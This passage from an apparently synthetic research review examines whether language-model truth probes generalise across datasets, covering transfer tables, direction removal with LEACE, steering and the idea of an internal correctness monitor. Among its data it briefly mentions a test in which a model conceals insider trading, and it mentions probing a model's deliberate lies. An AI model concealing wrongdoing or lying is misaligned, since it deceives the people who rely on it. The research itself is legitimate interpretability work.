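Logistic regression gained almost 10 points when the training data included the target dataset and others like it. On one set of news summaries, its accuracy rose from 64 to 90 per cent. A joint probe tested only on datasets it was trained on can therefore look much more general than it is.

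Accuracy near 70 per cent without training on the target task suggests that the tasks share something. It may not be truth, since GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers and the probe could be detecting that. Liu and colleagues combined outputs from many parts of the model, choosing each part because it worked well on at least one training dataset, so the shared signal is not a single direction in one hidden state.

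Cho and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale, training on three datasets that did not include the target. Like Liu and colleagues, they supplied the answers. The table shows the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column, averaged here from their results for each dataset, is for probes trained on the target itself. Those probes used eight dimensions instead of five.

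| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets, target left out | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

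For the two Qwen models, training a probe on three other datasets worked nearly as well as training it on the target dataset. Adding up unrelated local directions could not produce this result. The gains may be somewhat smaller than they appear, because the paper's appendix gives higher scores for some probes trained on TruthfulQA alone, such as an average of about 0.65 for Qwen2-1.5B. The GPT-2 models hardly improved. They are smaller than the other models and are the only ones without instruction training, so either difference could be the reason.

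The signal that transferred may have been the model's own verdict. When Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B directly whether the answers were correct, P(True) scored an average of 0.94 on the same three datasets, slightly better than the transferred probe. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48, while a classifier trained on the hidden states from that dataset scored 0.93. The hidden states therefore contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect, but TruthfulQA is also the dataset whose probe transferred worst. Part of that information may be the cautious tone of TruthfulQA's correct answers.

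The averages also leave out HaluEval, a collection of real and fabricated answers on which probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but points in another direction. But even GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.58 on SciQ. GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned that many of the answers, so the fabricated ones probably share some stylistic feature, and the reversed scores of the TruthfulQA probes may have little to do with truth.

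Azizian and colleagues' probes, by contrast, did substantially worse without training on the target. Their tasks were more varied, and the wrong answers were the models' own mistakes. The best results without training on the target come from answers supplied by someone else, and the false ones among these may be easier to recognise as implausible.

### Removing directions

Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states and checked what new probes could still find. In one experiment, they trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction v from every hidden state, and trained another probe on what was left:

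h′ = h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1

They repeated this several times, and the first five directions all had high accuracy across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a test in which the model conceals insider trading.

Two local signals could not produce this result. In the two-task example, deleting the direction (1, 1) leaves only (1, −1), which is right on task A and reversed on task B, so no second direction works on both. Finding five such directions suggests either that the tasks share something or that each has several local signals. The later probes may also have picked up remnants of the first signal, because this method doesn't always remove a signal completely, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

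They then deleted the general directions and those that only some of the datasets shared, and trained new probes on one dataset at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own dataset but did little better than chance on the others. This is direct evidence for local signals, which the excellent transfer between the five kinds of truth had hidden.

Another experiment used LEACE, which changes the hidden states just enough that no linear probe can detect one chosen kind of truth. Probes trained on the remaining kinds still scored perfectly on their own data, so the five kinds cannot all depend on one direction alone. But transfer between some of the remaining kinds collapsed, which would not have happened if every kind had an entirely separate signal. Both extreme positions in the debate are therefore wrong for this model and these statements.

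Ying and colleagues then estimated how widely each direction is shared. They assumed that a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from directions belonging to different groups of datasets, and looked for the simplest combination that fitted their results. Most of the weight went to directions shared by three to six datasets, and little to a fully general one.

That estimate probably understates the general direction. It is correct only if erasing one kind of truth removes every direction that kind shares with others. But LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a label with two values, and that direction may mix general and local parts. For example, if empirical truth shifts the hidden state along g + s, where g is general and s is local, removing g + s leaves part of g available to the other kinds of truth.

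### Steering with general and local directions

To see which directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's, and measured

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

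Local directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds in favour of the right answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7 per cent. It made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

This fits the idea that the general direction is a sum of local ones. The local direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general direction, so a sum that included it might do harm too. But the effects are tiny, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. A general truth direction could also exist without influencing which answer the model recalls. Roy and colleagues had likewise failed to correct any wrong answers by steering.

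Cho and colleagues got larger effects with a direction learned from TruthfulQA and tested on other TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 61 per cent when they pushed the hidden states towards "incorrect" and 52 per cent when they pushed them towards "correct". Random directions made almost no difference. They judged answers by counting the words they shared with the reference answers, so a shift towards more cautious wording might account for some of the improvement. They also didn't test whether the direction changes answers on other datasets, so the result supports a direction that works on TruthfulQA but not a general one.

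### One monitor or several

A general monitor would be a process in the model that evaluates the model's answers on any task and influences what the model does next, for example by making it hedge or try again. A truth direction shared by many tasks could be the output of such a monitor. It could also reflect something that accompanies right answers on many tasks, such as familiar wording, rather than an evaluation.

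If the apparently general direction is a sum, its generality comes from the researchers' classifier. The model might then have one check for recalled facts and another for arithmetic, or it might have no checks and only carry different traces of success on different tasks. The intermediate case that Ying and colleagues describe would mean several partly overlapping signals. *No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind. A direction trained on TriviaQA predicted correctness on other datasets but not on GSM8K's mathematics problems. That direction used only the question, though, so it forecasts success and cannot evaluate an answer.

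A model could have a general monitor even if its tasks shared no directions at all. It could keep separate signals for different tasks and combine them only when it has to judge an answer. There is some support for this idea, because P(True) works on many datasets without any training, and truth probes transfer better between some tasks when the model is asked whether a statement is correct. But a model that can judge an answer on request does not necessarily do so while writing. The combination might also be non-linear, in which case the methods in these studies could miss it.

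Most of Ying and colleagues' evidence concerns statements written for the model or its deliberate lies. A model can encode the right answer while lying, whereas a monitor of correctness has to catch unintentional mistakes. To test for a general correctness signal, researchers would need to train a probe on the model's own answers to many kinds of task, then check whether it can tell right from wrong answers to the same question in a skill it wasn't trained on. Azizian and colleagues came closest by using the models' own answers and holding out whole tasks. But they had only one answer per question, and they read the hidden states at the end of the response, so their probes may have missed a signal that was clearer at the answer itself.
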